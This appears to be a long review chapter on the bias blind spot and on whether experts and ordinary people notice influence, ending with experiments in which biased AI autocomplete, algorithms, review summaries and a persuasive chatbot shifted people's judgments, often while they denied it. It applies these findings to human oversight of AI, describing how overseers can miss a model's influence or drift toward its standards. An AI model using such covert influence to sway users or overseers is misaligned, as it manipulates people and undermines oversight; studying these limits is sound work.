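The best-known explanation is what Emily Pronin calls the introspection illusion. A person checks herself for bias by searching her thoughts for signs of it, such as a wish for a particular result. Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that most biases leave no such sign, so she finds nothing and concludes that she was objective. She can't search a colleague's thoughts, so she judges his behavior by what she knows about people. If he calls a test worthless after failing it, she concludes that he is biased.

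*Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (Pronin and Kugler, 2007) examined this with a sham test of social intelligence. The researchers told all the test-takers that they had scored badly, then recorded them thinking aloud about whether the test was valid. The test-takers rated its validity and said how much their score had biased that rating. Observers saw the score and the rating, and half of them also heard the recording. The more harshly test-takers rated the test, the more bias observers saw in them (a correlation of 0.48), but test-takers' views of their own bias were only weakly related to how harshly they rated it (0.17). Hearing the recording made no difference to the observers' judgments. Distrust probably doesn't explain this, because most people in new groups of observers considered the recorded thoughts genuine.

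Observers who had access to someone's thoughts still gave them little weight, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain the gap. The comparison between the correlations is less certain because only 27 people took the test. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. However, a second experiment with a different bias produced the same pattern, with correlations of 0.34 for observers and 0.09 for people judging themselves.

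Pronin (2009, in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*) describes two further experiments that show that people judge their own bias by their thoughts and feelings. In one, Californian students voted on dull ballot measures, such as the maximum cargo size at a port, which the researchers had randomly labelled as Democratic or Republican. The labels strongly affected the votes, but voters thought their party had influenced them less than observers thought it had. Voters who admitted to party influence tended to be those who had consciously thought about their party's position.

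In the other study, students read about a plan to penalise university applicants from the northeastern United States. The plan irritated students from that region, and they took their irritation as a sign of bias. The researchers printed everything on purple paper and told some students that the colour had been annoying people. Northeasterners who could blame the paper for their irritation rated themselves as less biased than the other Northeasterners did. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it is hard to explain unless the students were treating their feelings as evidence of bias. An overseer may likewise suspect an AI system's influence when its argument annoys or excites her, and miss influence that comes with no feeling.

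The introspection account also predicts that people will deny bias most firmly when they have just made a judgment, because they then have fresh thoughts to inspect. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, found this in two experiments with Cornell students. Students who had just predicted their own futures or rated their own traits saw less bias in their answers than other students expected in answers they themselves might give. A wish to look good doesn't obviously predict this, since admitting to bias in general is hardly more flattering than admitting to it in a particular answer. An overseer may therefore be more likely to deny influence when asked "did the system influence this verdict?" than when asked "does it ever influence you?"

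Teaching people about the limits of introspection can remove the gap between how biased they think they are and how biased they think others are. Pronin and Kugler had some students read an article on how often unconscious cues guide behaviour, and those students then rated themselves as no less biased than their classmates. Students who read an unrelated article still rated themselves as less biased. But the students only changed a general rating of themselves, and nobody tested whether they had become better at telling which of their judgments were biased. An overseer could learn to say "I'm probably as biased as anyone" without being able to identify any verdict that the AI had influenced.

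### Taking one's own view as reality

A second explanation is naive realism, the assumption that one sees the world as it is. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that the blind spot arises partly because other people's judgments sometimes differ from one's own. Someone who assumes they see an issue as it is will conclude that something is distorting the view of anyone who disagrees. This explanation predicts that people will see bias mainly in those who disagree with them, and that they will regard their own background as a source of insight.

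Ehrlinger and colleagues tested the second prediction at campus events about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Jewish, Arab and Muslim students each thought that a personal connection to the region biased people on the other side more than it biased them. Arab and Muslim students rated their own connection as more illuminating than biasing. An overseer who has worked with one model for months could easily judge that experience the same way, and she might be partly right, since people do learn from familiarity.

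A follow-up helps to separate this explanation from the introspection illusion. The researchers asked athletes about a committee deciding who could use a new weight room, which was then open only to varsity athletes. Varsity athletes thought that a fellow varsity athlete's status would help him see the issue clearly, but that an intramural athlete's status would get in the way. Intramural athletes thought the reverse. Both groups were judging strangers, whose thoughts they couldn't inspect, so introspection can't fully explain the results. Ehrlinger and colleagues suggest that people may use their own thoughts as a stand-in for those of someone on their side. That would make the introspection account consistent with the results, but also harder to test. Group loyalty could also explain them.

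### The wish to think well of oneself

The most obvious explanation is that bias is a fault and people like to think they have few faults. On its own, this predicts that people will see any embarrassing failing more in others than in themselves, whether or not they can notice their own. The introspection account predicts this difference mainly for failings that people don't notice in themselves.

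Pronin and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by surveying 76 travellers at San Francisco airport. Six psychology students rated 16 biases for how aware people eventually become of them and how badly they reflect on a person. Travellers claimed to be less prone than others to the hard-to-notice biases (by 0.53 points) but not to the noticeable ones (0.04). They also claimed to be less prone to the embarrassing biases (0.61) but not to the harmless ones (−0.05). The hard-to-notice biases were mostly also the embarrassing ones, so the survey couldn't separate the explanations, as the researchers acknowledged. If anything, embarrassment predicted the travellers' claims better.

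The 2021 replication supports a role for both. People rated themselves better than others even on failings that aren't biases, such as procrastination, which suggests that self-flattery contributes. But the gap was larger for biases, so self-flattery probably isn't the only cause.

### Does the survey create the effect?

Mandel and colleagues suspect that much of the blind spot comes from how researchers ask the question. A typical survey begins by stating that psychologists have found some tendency in people. A participant who then rates the average person as prone to it is repeating what she just read, but the statement implies nothing about her in particular. If this explanation is right, people should rate others above the middle of the scale, and their ratings of themselves should vary more. Mandel and colleagues found both patterns. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated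 others above the midpoint, and 50% rated themselves above it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If people think others are more biased, for whatever reason, more of them will rate others above the midpoint. Ratings of oneself might also vary more simply because people know more about themselves. Mandel and colleagues didn't vary the opening statement to see whether the gap changes, which would be a better test. The account also doesn't easily explain another experiment by Pronin and colleagues, in which everyone read the same description of the bias and judged a particular person. Pairs of students took a sham test, and one of each pair got a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought better of the test than the low scorer did. Members of those pairs believed that their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion (4.30 out of 7) more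 than their own score had influenced theirs (3.57). But when the question named a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was too small to rule out chance, so this experiment isn't decisive either.

Mandel and colleagues also challenge the introspection account. They asked 404 people how they had decided who was biased. People reported relying more on how people generally behave than on what the person being judged was thinking, both for themselves and for others, though the difference was smaller for themselves. How much someone favoured introspection when judging themselves explained only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot. This counts against the theory, but the test depends on people knowing how they reached a judgment. In the studies of home and film choices described earlier, fewer than half of participants could identify their method.

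### Ability, and actual bias

Studies disagree about whether more capable people have smaller blind spots, and the relationships they report are weak, so employers probably can't solve the problem by hiring for ability. According to Mandel and colleagues, West and colleagues reported in 2012 that people who did better on several measures of thinking had somewhat larger blind spots. Scopelliti and colleagues later found that blind spots were slightly smaller in people with higher self-reported maths scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test (a correlation of −0.13), and in people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers (−0.23). Mandel and colleagues measured ability directly and found that abler people had slightly larger blind spots in both of their experiments (0.20). Abler people rated themselves as less biased in the first experiment and rated others as more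 biased in the second.

More able people could have larger blind spots and still judge themselves correctly, if they really are less biased. Mandel and colleagues tested this by giving the 404 participants tasks that produce six biases. In the anchoring task, average estimates were 190 in one version and 845 in the other. People who claimed to be less prone to anchoring than others were no less affected by it. The same was true of four of the other biases. The exception was the halo effect, in which one good quality influences judgments of other qualities. For that bias, people with larger blind spots were less biased. Scopelliti and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between the blind spot and performance on a broad set of decision-making tests, although with 100 people they could have missed a modest one.

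Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with larger blind spots gave less weight to other people's opinions and gained less from training meant to reduce a different bias. If this extends to advice from AI systems, which they didn't test, an overseer who insists that she is hard to sway might be slightly harder to sway, but she would also be slower to accept a good argument or a warning that her judgment had drifted.

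### From a group's average to one person's denial

In the study of 91 students, Pronin and colleagues assumed that at most 46 could really be better than average. Since 79 claimed to be, at least 33 were wrong. Nineteen of the 79 admitted that they had flattered themselves. Of the 60 who didn't, at least 14 must have been mistaken, but we can't tell which ones. The share of mistaken students who admitted it, or the sensitivity of the admissions, could therefore be anything from zero to 19/33 (58%). Even this range depends on the 91 being typical, because they were comparing themselves with Stanford students in general.

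The gap between ratings also doesn't show which rating is wrong. Pronin notes in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2007) that people can overestimate how biased others are. An overseer who rates her own bias 3 and her colleagues' bias 5 may have underrated her own, or she may have rated herself correctly and overrated her colleagues.

A general rating of how easily one is influenced also differs from a report about a particular verdict. Suppose an AI system changes 10 of one reviewer's 100 verdicts, while her colleagues average 30. She correctly says she is less easily influenced than they are, but if she denies being influenced in each of those 10 cases, her sensitivity is zero. A second reviewer, with 40 changed verdicts, wrongly rates himself as less easily influenced than his colleagues, yet correctly flags 30 of the 40. Both would get a positive score on a blind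 spot survey, although his reports about individual verdicts are far more useful than hers.

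## Are experts better than other people at recognising influence?

Overseers of AI systems are often experts. Experts might be expected to notice when something has influenced them, because they know what should count in their field and have made similar judgments many times. Testing this requires measuring, in the same people, how much something changed their judgments and whether they said it had. Few studies measure both, and the best known of them is about house prices.

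### Estate agents and the listing price

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) asked estate agents to value a house for sale in Tucson, Arizona (procedure described in Plous, 1993, *Anchoring and Adjustment*). Each agent had 20 minutes to walk around the property and a ten-page packet with the information agents normally use, such as recent sales nearby. The packets were identical except for the listing price, which was 4% or 11–12% above or below the official appraisal. The table gives the agents' average answers for a house officially appraised at $135,000.

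| Listing price in the packet | $119,900 | $129,900 | $139,900 | $149,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraised value | $114,204 | $126,772 | $125,041 | $128,754 |
| Recommended selling price | $117,745 | $127,836 | $128,530 | $130,981 |
| Reasonable price to pay | $111,454 | $123,209 | $124,653 | $127,318 |
| Lowest offer to accept | $111,136 | $122,254 | $121,884 | $123,818 |

The agents thought the house was overpriced whatever the packet said, so they didn't simply accept the listing price. It still moved them. Their appraisals were $14,550 higher at the top listing price than at the bottom one, and the two listing prices were $30,000 apart:

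anchoring index = 14,550 / 30,000 = 48.5%

The anchoring index is the change in people's estimates as a percentage of the change in the anchor. It is 0% if they ignore the anchor and 100% if their estimates move as much as the anchor does.

The average appraisal rose by $12,568 when the listing price rose $10,000 from its lowest level, but by only $1,982 over the next $20,000. The agents may have been better at resisting an inflated price than a low one. The averages may also be noisy, because the study spread a few dozen agents over two houses and four prices.

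Northcraft and Neale also had students value the houses. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman puts the anchoring index at 41% for the agents and 48% for business students with no real estate experience. His figure for the agents is lower than the appraisal figure above, but close to the table's 42% for lowest offers. On either figure, expertise did little to protect the agents from anchoring.

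Secondary accounts differ more on how many people recognised the effect. According to Plous, only one agent in ten mentioned the listing price when asked for their top three considerations. The others could have ranked it fourth, so leaving it out isn't quite a denial. The New Zealand news site interest.co.nz, quoting the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, reports that 81% of the agents and 63% of the non-experts said the listing price had no effect on them. Requarth says the students admitted the influence and the agents largely denied it, but if Ariely's figures are right, most of the students denied it too.

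### How good could the reports have been?

These figures set an upper limit on how well each group reported the influence. If nobody's estimate moved further than the listing price did, the agents' estimates could move by 41% on average only if the price influenced at least 41 in every 100 agents, and more if it moved some of them only part of the way. At most 19 in 100 said it had any effect, so on that assumption the sensitivity of their reports was at most 19/41.

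| | Agents | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring index | 41% | 48% |
| Said the listing price had some effect | 19% | 37% |
| Highest possible sensitivity | 46% | 77% |
| Sensitivity if the price influenced everyone | 19% | 37% |

The true sensitivities were probably nearer the bottom row, since the price is unlikely to have fully swayed some agents and had no effect on most of the others. The inputs are secondhand and the groups were small, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. But if they are roughly right, at least 22 in 100 agents were wrong when they said the price had no effect. The students were better at recognising the influence, but still not good at it.

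Expertise may not have made the agents less perceptive. Plous thinks many were unaware of the effect, but he allows that some may have been reluctant to admit relying on a price that somebody else supplied. Agents had more to lose than students by admitting it, because their living depends on being able to value a house.

The students may also have been influenced in a way that was easier to report. In a later experiment, described in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019) found an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents and 86% for undergraduates. They suggest that the students had no idea what the property was worth and deliberately started from the list price, whereas the agents relied on it automatically. The percentages alone can't confirm this interpretation, but it fits the evidence on introspection, which suggests that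 people report a conscious strategy much better than an influence they never attended to. Similarly, a novice who can't follow a model's proof may knowingly rely on the model's verdict and say so, while an expert who works through the proof herself may sincerely believe that her judgement rested only on her own check.

### An anchor can change the reasons

The agents in Northcraft and Neale's study said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. They were probably telling the truth, but a listing price can affect which features an agent notices.

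*Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) proposes that an anchor brings to mind whatever fits it and makes everything else harder to think of. Someone who sees a low price for a bus trip may imagine hard seats and diesel fumes, while someone who sees a high one may imagine a luxury coach with reclining seats. If so, asking people how the item resembles the anchor should change nothing, because they are already thinking about that, while asking how it differs should reduce the anchor's effect. Chapman and Johnson found both results. Asking about differences is useful in practice because it can reduce an anchor's influence on people who don't believe it is influencing them.

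Professional appraisals show a similar pattern. In *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues studied properties that were valued twice within six months, once by an appraiser who knew the price in the sales contract and once by an appraiser who didn't. Appraisers who knew the price gave valuations 4.2% to 8.3% higher on average, or $12,600 to $24,900 on a $300,000 home. They were also more than twice as likely to value the property at or above the contract price. The two groups differed in how they described the properties, which comparable sales they chose, how they adjusted those prices and how much weight they gave each one.

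These were real appraisals, not an experiment, so the appraisers may have had commercial reasons to support a price that the buyer and seller had already agreed. Some may have done this deliberately. Either way, the file would contain a full set of reasons for the higher figure, and a reader who checked each one might find nothing false. Likewise, every reason in an overseer's written case for approving a model might be true and relevant, even if the model's own account had determined which reasons she looked for.

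### Criminal sentences and dice

Estate agents have some reason to rely on a listing price, because sellers usually know something about their houses. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack ran three experiments in which German legal professionals considered a proposed sentence from a source that should have carried no weight. In the first it came from a journalist's question, and in the second the researchers said they had chosen it at random. In the third, participants read about a shoplifter and rolled a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to total either 3 or 9. They said whether the sentence should be more or less than that number of months, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled a 9 chose about eight months on average and those who rolled a 3 about five, a difference half as large as the difference between the rolls (an anchoring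 index of 50%). Neither expertise nor experience reduced the effect.

The participants could all see that dice have nothing to do with shoplifting. But if someone asked a lawyer whether the dice had influenced her, she could easily confuse knowing that the number should have no effect on the sentence with knowing that it had none.

Later research strongly supports anchoring in general. In the first Many Labs project (2014), Klein and colleagues repeated classic experiments in 36 samples and found larger anchoring effects than in the original work. Bystranowski and colleagues (2021) pooled 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions and found a clear overall effect. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* (2025) also describes anchoring as robust across many conditions, but its overview draws mainly on reviews by Englich, Mussweiler, Strack and their collaborators,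 so its support for the dice result isn't very independent.

The evidence on plainly random anchors is more mixed. The encyclopedia article *Anchoring effect* (2026) notes that a few studies that used obviously random procedures, such as rolling a die, found no anchoring, but Chapman and Johnson found it with completely random anchors. The Many Labs result can't settle this because its anchors were informative. For example, participants learned that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York before they estimated the distance.

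This uncertainty matters less for AI oversight than it might appear to. A model's recommendation is much more like a listing price than a dice roll, because it usually carries some information and an overseer has good reason to look at it. The evidence that such anchors move experts is strong, and it also covers less formal settings. *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited* (Black, 1997) found that negotiators familiar with property often discounted pricing information that was hard to work with and based their expectations on the seller's asking price.

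### Why experience may not help

Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience produces expertise only when it comes with immediate and accurate feedback. Judges and estate agents can become very good at their work without ever getting feedback on how an anchor, such as a prosecutor's request or a listing price, affects them. A judge may hear that a higher court has overturned her sentence, but she never learns what she would have imposed if the prosecutor had asked for six months less. An estate agent eventually finds out what a house sold for, but the listing price may itself have raised the sale price.

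Familiarity with a subject doesn't seem to provide that feedback either. Between 1985 and 1987, Plous asked more than 2,000 people how likely a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Some first said whether the chance was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% or 99%. The first group then gave lower estimates than people who saw no number, and the second group gave higher ones. The effect did not appear to depend on how familiar people were with nuclear issues or how much they worried about them. But someone who follows the news about nuclear weapons has had even less feedback on such estimates than an estate agent has on house prices.

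### What forensic experts believe about themselves

Forensic examiners compare fingerprints, DNA and other evidence for the courts, and their profession has argued about bias for years. Kukucka, Kassin, Zapf and Dror (2017), in *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, surveyed 403 of them in 21 countries. The share who saw bias as a cause for concern fell as the question came closer to home:

- 71% saw it as a concern in forensic science as a whole.
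- 52% saw it as a concern in their own specialty.
- 26% saw it as a concern in their own judgments.

In addition, 37% said their own judgments were 100% accurate. More experienced examiners answered no differently from the rest.

Zapf and colleagues (2018) put similar questions to 1,099 mental health professionals who assess people for the courts. Again, more of them acknowledged bias in their peers' judgments than in their own. Here the answers did vary with experience, and more experienced evaluators were less likely to see bias as a concern in their own work. They may have been less aware of their bias, or they may really have been less biased. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't measure bias.

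The gap between 71% and 26% is also less damning than it looks. If one examiner in ten were badly biased and everyone knew that rate, all examiners could reasonably call bias a concern for the field, since a wrong fingerprint match can send someone to prison. Nine in ten could also correctly say that bias isn't a concern in their own judgments. The claim of 100% accuracy is harder to defend. An examiner with an error rate of only 0.5% would make about five mistakes in 1,000 comparisons, and may never hear about any of them.

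Experiments on the same professions show that the influence is real. Fingerprint examiners have sometimes reversed their own earlier conclusions when researchers gave them the same prints with a different story. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) describes an experiment by Murrie and colleagues in which forensic mental health professionals reviewed an offender's file and scored his risk on two standard tools. They believed the case was real. The researchers varied only which side the experts thought had hired them. Those who thought it was the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought it was the defence, by up to d = 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, this difference would put about 80% of the prosecution's experts above the average expert for the defence.

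Records of actual trials couldn't have established that being hired by one side influences experts, because experts choose which work to accept. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty and found that 18 would take capital cases from the defence, or from the defence and the court, but not from the prosecution. None would work only for the prosecution. The psychologists most opposed to the death penalty were the most willing to work for the defence, so some of the apparent effect of being hired by one side comes from differences between experts that existed before they were hired. Murrie and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling which side each expert believed was paying.

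The surveys and experiments suggest that many forensic experts underestimate their own bias. But they involved different people, so an evaluator who told Zapf and colleagues that bias was no concern in his work might have scored the offender the same way for either side. Northcraft and Neale's design is stronger, despite its small groups, because the researchers measured the valuations of the same people who explained them. It still can't show which agents' explanations were wrong, since each agent saw only one listing price for a house.

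### Doctors and drug company gifts

Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of Principles and Pens*, asked trainee doctors about gifts and visits from drug companies. Sixty-one percent said that such promotion did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought that other doctors were equally unaffected.

An older study by Orlowski and Wateska (1992) comes closer to measuring both whether doctors deny being influenced and whether they are. Drug companies offered doctors at one hospital free trips to two symposia at holiday resorts, and the researchers interviewed ten of the doctors invited to each. Most said the trip would not change what they prescribed. The hospital's average use of one promoted drug then rose from 81 units to 272, and of the other from 34 to 87. Use at other large hospitals did not change in the same way.

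The doctors were making a forecast rather than reporting on something that had already happened. The prescribing figures are for the hospital as a whole, so they don't show which of the doctors changed their prescribing. Some may also have learned a good reason to use the drug. That would still be influence, though not necessarily harmful, and their prediction would still have been wrong.

The gifts need not be large. DeJong and colleagues (2016) linked records of company-sponsored meals, which cost less than $20 on average, to prescriptions under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. For all four drugs studied, doctors who had accepted even one meal promoting the brand prescribed it over its competitors more often than doctors who had accepted none. This correlation is weaker evidence of influence than a randomised experiment would be, because companies may prefer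 to feed doctors who already like their products. However, the study covers far more doctors than the resort study.

The parallel with AI oversight is loose, since the companies bought doctors meals and a model doesn't do that for its overseers. But these doctors were highly trained, had a professional duty to put patients first, and knew exactly what the companies were trying to do, and their confidence still wasn't a good guide to their behaviour. An overseer who knows that a model may be trying to win her approval shouldn't assume that this knowledge is enough for her to recognise its influence.

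### What training changes

Training makes experts more likely to say that they might be biased. In the survey by Kukucka and colleagues, 36% of examiners trained in cognitive bias saw bias as a concern in their own judgments, compared with 12% of those without this training. Zapf and colleagues also found more concern about bias among trained evaluators. Some of this difference may have existed before the training, because people who already worry about bias are more likely to sign up for a course on it.

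Even if training caused the whole difference, it might not have made anyone's answers more accurate. If bias had affected the work of exactly 50 of 100 untrained examiners and 50 of 100 trained ones, the survey percentages would fit two very different outcomes for the trained group.

| | Say they are biased | Biased examiners who say so | Unbiased examiners who say they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
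| Untrained, answers unrelated to actual bias | 12 | 6 of 50 (12%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Trained, answers unrelated to actual bias | 36 | 18 of 50 (36%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Trained, answers as accurate as possible | 36 | 36 of 50 (72%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |

In the second row, the trained examiners are three times as likely to admit bias, but half of those who admit it are biased, the same share as in the whole group, so an admission is not evidence of bias. Sensitivity has risen by 24 points and specificity has fallen by 24. In the last row, everyone who admits bias is biased. The survey can't distinguish these two cases because it only counts how many people say yes.

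A better test would assign the training at random and then have everyone value several houses, some listed close to their official appraisal and others far from it. Trained agents who had learned to recognise influence would report more of it than untrained agents where a distant listing price had shifted their valuations, and no more elsewhere. If they reported more of it for every house, the training would only have taught them to be modest. That might still be useful, because an expert who accepts that she could be biased may be more willing to let someone check her judgement.

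### What expertise does provide

Experts have an advantage over novices, but mostly in resisting influence. A pharmacist who reads a model's note about a patient leaflet will reject a dosage she knows to be dangerous, while a reviewer with no medical training might accept it. The estate agents in Da Silva and colleagues' experiment were swayed less than the students, and Northcraft and Neale's agents hardly responded to the difference between a slightly low price and a very high one. But Requarth cites a study in which a computer aid made the most skilled mammogram readers worse at finding difficult cancers.

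Resisting influence can make an expert's denials more trustworthy even if she is no better at noticing influence. Suppose a model's notes change 10 of a pharmacist's 100 verdicts and 40 of a novice's 100, and both reviewers say every time that the notes made no difference. Both have a sensitivity of zero, because neither recognised any case of influence, but the pharmacist's denials are right 90% of the time and the novice's 60%. The pharmacist's record is better only because her knowledge of medicines helps her resist the notes. She would lose this advantage if she had to judge something outside that knowledge, or if the notes contained no errors for her to catch but left out the side effects.

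## Do people notice when an AI system has changed their judgment?

Several research teams have tested the influence of AI systems directly, rather than using stand-ins such as listing prices and free meals. They measured how far people's judgments moved and asked those people what had influenced or helped them. People often missed the influence or underestimated it. They were better at recognizing it when an AI system argued with them openly, but noticing it doesn't seem to have helped them resist it.

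### Suggestions that people could ignore

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays, many of them with a biased autocomplete tool. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiments worked. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed and could press tab to accept one. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, which had been instructed to favour testing. Afterwards everyone gave their opinions on testing and on unrelated topics, which were included to disguise the study's purpose.

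People who wrote with the tool ended up closer to its position than people who wrote alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading a list of the AI's arguments before writing without the tool, as a third group did, had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the people with the tool who never accepted a suggestion, about 30% of them. They weren't a random subset, so comparing them with unaided writers is less reliable. But the result suggests that a system can influence people even when they reject its suggestions, which is what Requarth feared for the neuroscientist who feels free to ignore AI comments on her grant proposals.

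The second experiment used GPT-4 and had 1,097 participants. They gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with the tool moved from their earlier opinions toward its side, while those who wrote without it didn't.

Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced. Most also completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that few people realise when a chatbot is pushing them toward a view (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

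An average shift can't show how many of those denials were false. Suppose 100 people use the tool, 48 of them move by one point and 52 don't move at all. If 60 people deny any influence, at least 8 of them are wrong, but as many as 48 could be. The sensitivity of their reports could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 83% (40/48). The earlier opinions recorded in the second experiment would help narrow this range but wouldn't give an exact figure, because a person's opinion can also change over several weeks for reasons unrelated to the tool.

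### More credit for good advice than for bad

People's reports of an AI system's influence may depend on how good they think the system is. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found evidence of this in a 120-person experiment, one of a series with 1,401 participants in total. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. They then chose how much weight their own estimate and an algorithm's should get in a joint decision. They saw the algorithm's estimate only after that, so any change in their own estimates had to come from earlier trials.

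Participants did 30 trials alone and then 30 with each of three algorithms. The accurate algorithm always gave the right percentage. The biased one overstated it by about 25 points on average. The noisy one's errors were just as large on average but went in both directions. The table gives the averages for the participants' own estimates.

| Algorithm | Average lean to the right | Average error | Influence that participants reported |
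|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 15.0 | (not applicable) |
| Accurate | 1.3 | 13.5 | Highest |
| Biased | 2.7 | 14.7 | Lower |
| Noisy | 1.2 | 14.4 | Lower, and not reliably different from biased |

The biased algorithm pushed people's estimates about two points to the right, and the accurate one reduced their average error by about one and a half points. Glickman and Sharot found that these changes were equal in size when put on a common scale. But people reported more influence from the accurate algorithm than from the biased one (d = 0.57). They reported about as much influence from the biased algorithm as from the noisy one, which had no detectable effect on their bias or error.

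These reports followed the algorithm's quality more closely than its effect. Nisbett and Wilson's account would predict this, since it seems natural that good advice changes your mind and bad advice doesn't. An overseer who reasons this way would be least likely to report influence from a model she considers unreliable. A false denial would do the most harm in this case, because the influence is more likely to have made her judgment worse.

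A more charitable reading is that participants may have been thinking of their decisions about how much weight each algorithm deserved when they answered. If so, they could have described the joint decisions correctly while overlooking the change in their own estimates. A shift of two points out of 100 is also easy to miss.

Small effects can grow, however. Glickman and Sharot had another 50 people work only with the biased algorithm for five blocks of trials. Their average lean was about five points, and it increased over the blocks. In a different experiment, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI called about 65% of the groups sad, though only half were. Before working with the AI, participants called 49.9% of the groups sad. By the last of six blocks, they called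 61.4% sad in their first answers, before seeing the AI's.

Overseers often record their own verdict before seeing the model's, so that the model's verdict can't anchor theirs on that case. This precaution doesn't stop them from gradually learning the model's standard. A reviewer who compared her scores with the model's on 300 leaflets could drift toward its way of scoring and still sincerely say that she had scored every leaflet first.

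### Readers who preferred human reviews

Online shoppers also seem to underestimate how much an AI system has changed their minds. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to consider buying four products for a friend. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product after each of these three sources. The researchers measured each source's influence by the change in rating right after participants read it. They also had participants rank the three sources by how much each had helped them decide.

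Participants usually ranked the reviews first, with the summary and the description far behind. The next table compares these rankings with the changes in participants' ratings. Each column sums to 100%, so the lower rows show shares of all cases, not just of the mismatches.

| | Likelihood of buying | Opinion of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking matched the source with more influence | 67.4% | 66.2% |
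| Reviews ranked higher, but the summary had more influence | 27.8% | 28.3% |
| Summary ranked higher, but the reviews had more influence | 4.8% | 5.5% |

When people were wrong, they understated the AI's influence far more often than they overstated it. Their two-thirds accuracy should be compared with the score a person would get by always ranking the reviews above the summary.

Participants ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases. On likelihood of buying, 4.8 points of that were mistakes, which leaves 10.8 points. If those were all cases in which the summary really had more influence, the calculation is:

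summary had more influence = 27.8 + 10.8 = 38.6% of cases

participants recognised this = 10.8 / 38.6 = 28% of those cases

Always choosing the reviews would then have been right 61.4% of the time, only six points below the participants' accuracy. But Wang and colleagues also say that the summary had more influence in only about 27–28% of cases. This fits their other figures if the two sources often had equal influence and the researchers counted these ties as matches. In that case, participants almost never recognised when the summary had influenced them more, and they would have done better by always choosing the reviews, which would have matched 72% of the time. Ties were probably common, since between 23% and 60% of ratings didn't change, depending on the source and on whether the summary and the reviews agreed. Therefore, when the AI summary had more influence, participants recognised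 this somewhere between roughly zero and 28% of the time.

Even so, some of these apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. Helpfulness isn't the same as influence, and a shopper could know that the summary had moved her while finding the reviews more useful. The summary's effect also depended on order. It moved opinions by about 0.9 points when people saw it before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 when they saw it afterwards. Someone who reads a glowing summary and then glowing reviews will change her opinion mostly after the summary, so most of the change is attributed to it, even if the reviews alone would have moved her just as far. If she then ranks the reviews higher, she may be right about what she would have concluded without the AI.

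Participants tended to rank a source higher the more it had influenced them. The correlations were weak, between 0.22 and 0.25 in magnitude, but about the same for the summaries as for the reviews. Participants could therefore partly tell when a summary had affected them more than usual, even though they ranked summaries too low overall.

### Noticing the influence and moving anyway

Self-report looks more reliable in an experiment on investment advice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people with stock-market experience to rank three real but anonymised drug companies as long-term investments. Each participant then discussed the companies with a chatbot, GPT-5.4, for up to ten minutes and ranked them again. The researchers had assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of the participant's views. The chatbot presented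 this ranking as its own judgment and argued for it.

The chatbot used the same evidence about the companies for everyone, but for half of the participants it tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, income, household and values. The researchers also varied whether its style matched the participant's personality, but this had no reliable effect on decisions.

| | Arguments not tailored | Arguments tailored |
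|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement toward the chatbot's ranking (maximum 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Influence they reported (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

People who received tailored arguments moved further and also reported more influence. This is the opposite of what happened with autocomplete, probably in large part because the task was different. The chatbot stated and defended a position, and participants then had to decide openly whether to keep their own. They also saw their first ranking next to the chatbot's throughout the conversation, so unlike the students in the busing discussions, they didn't have to remember where they had started.

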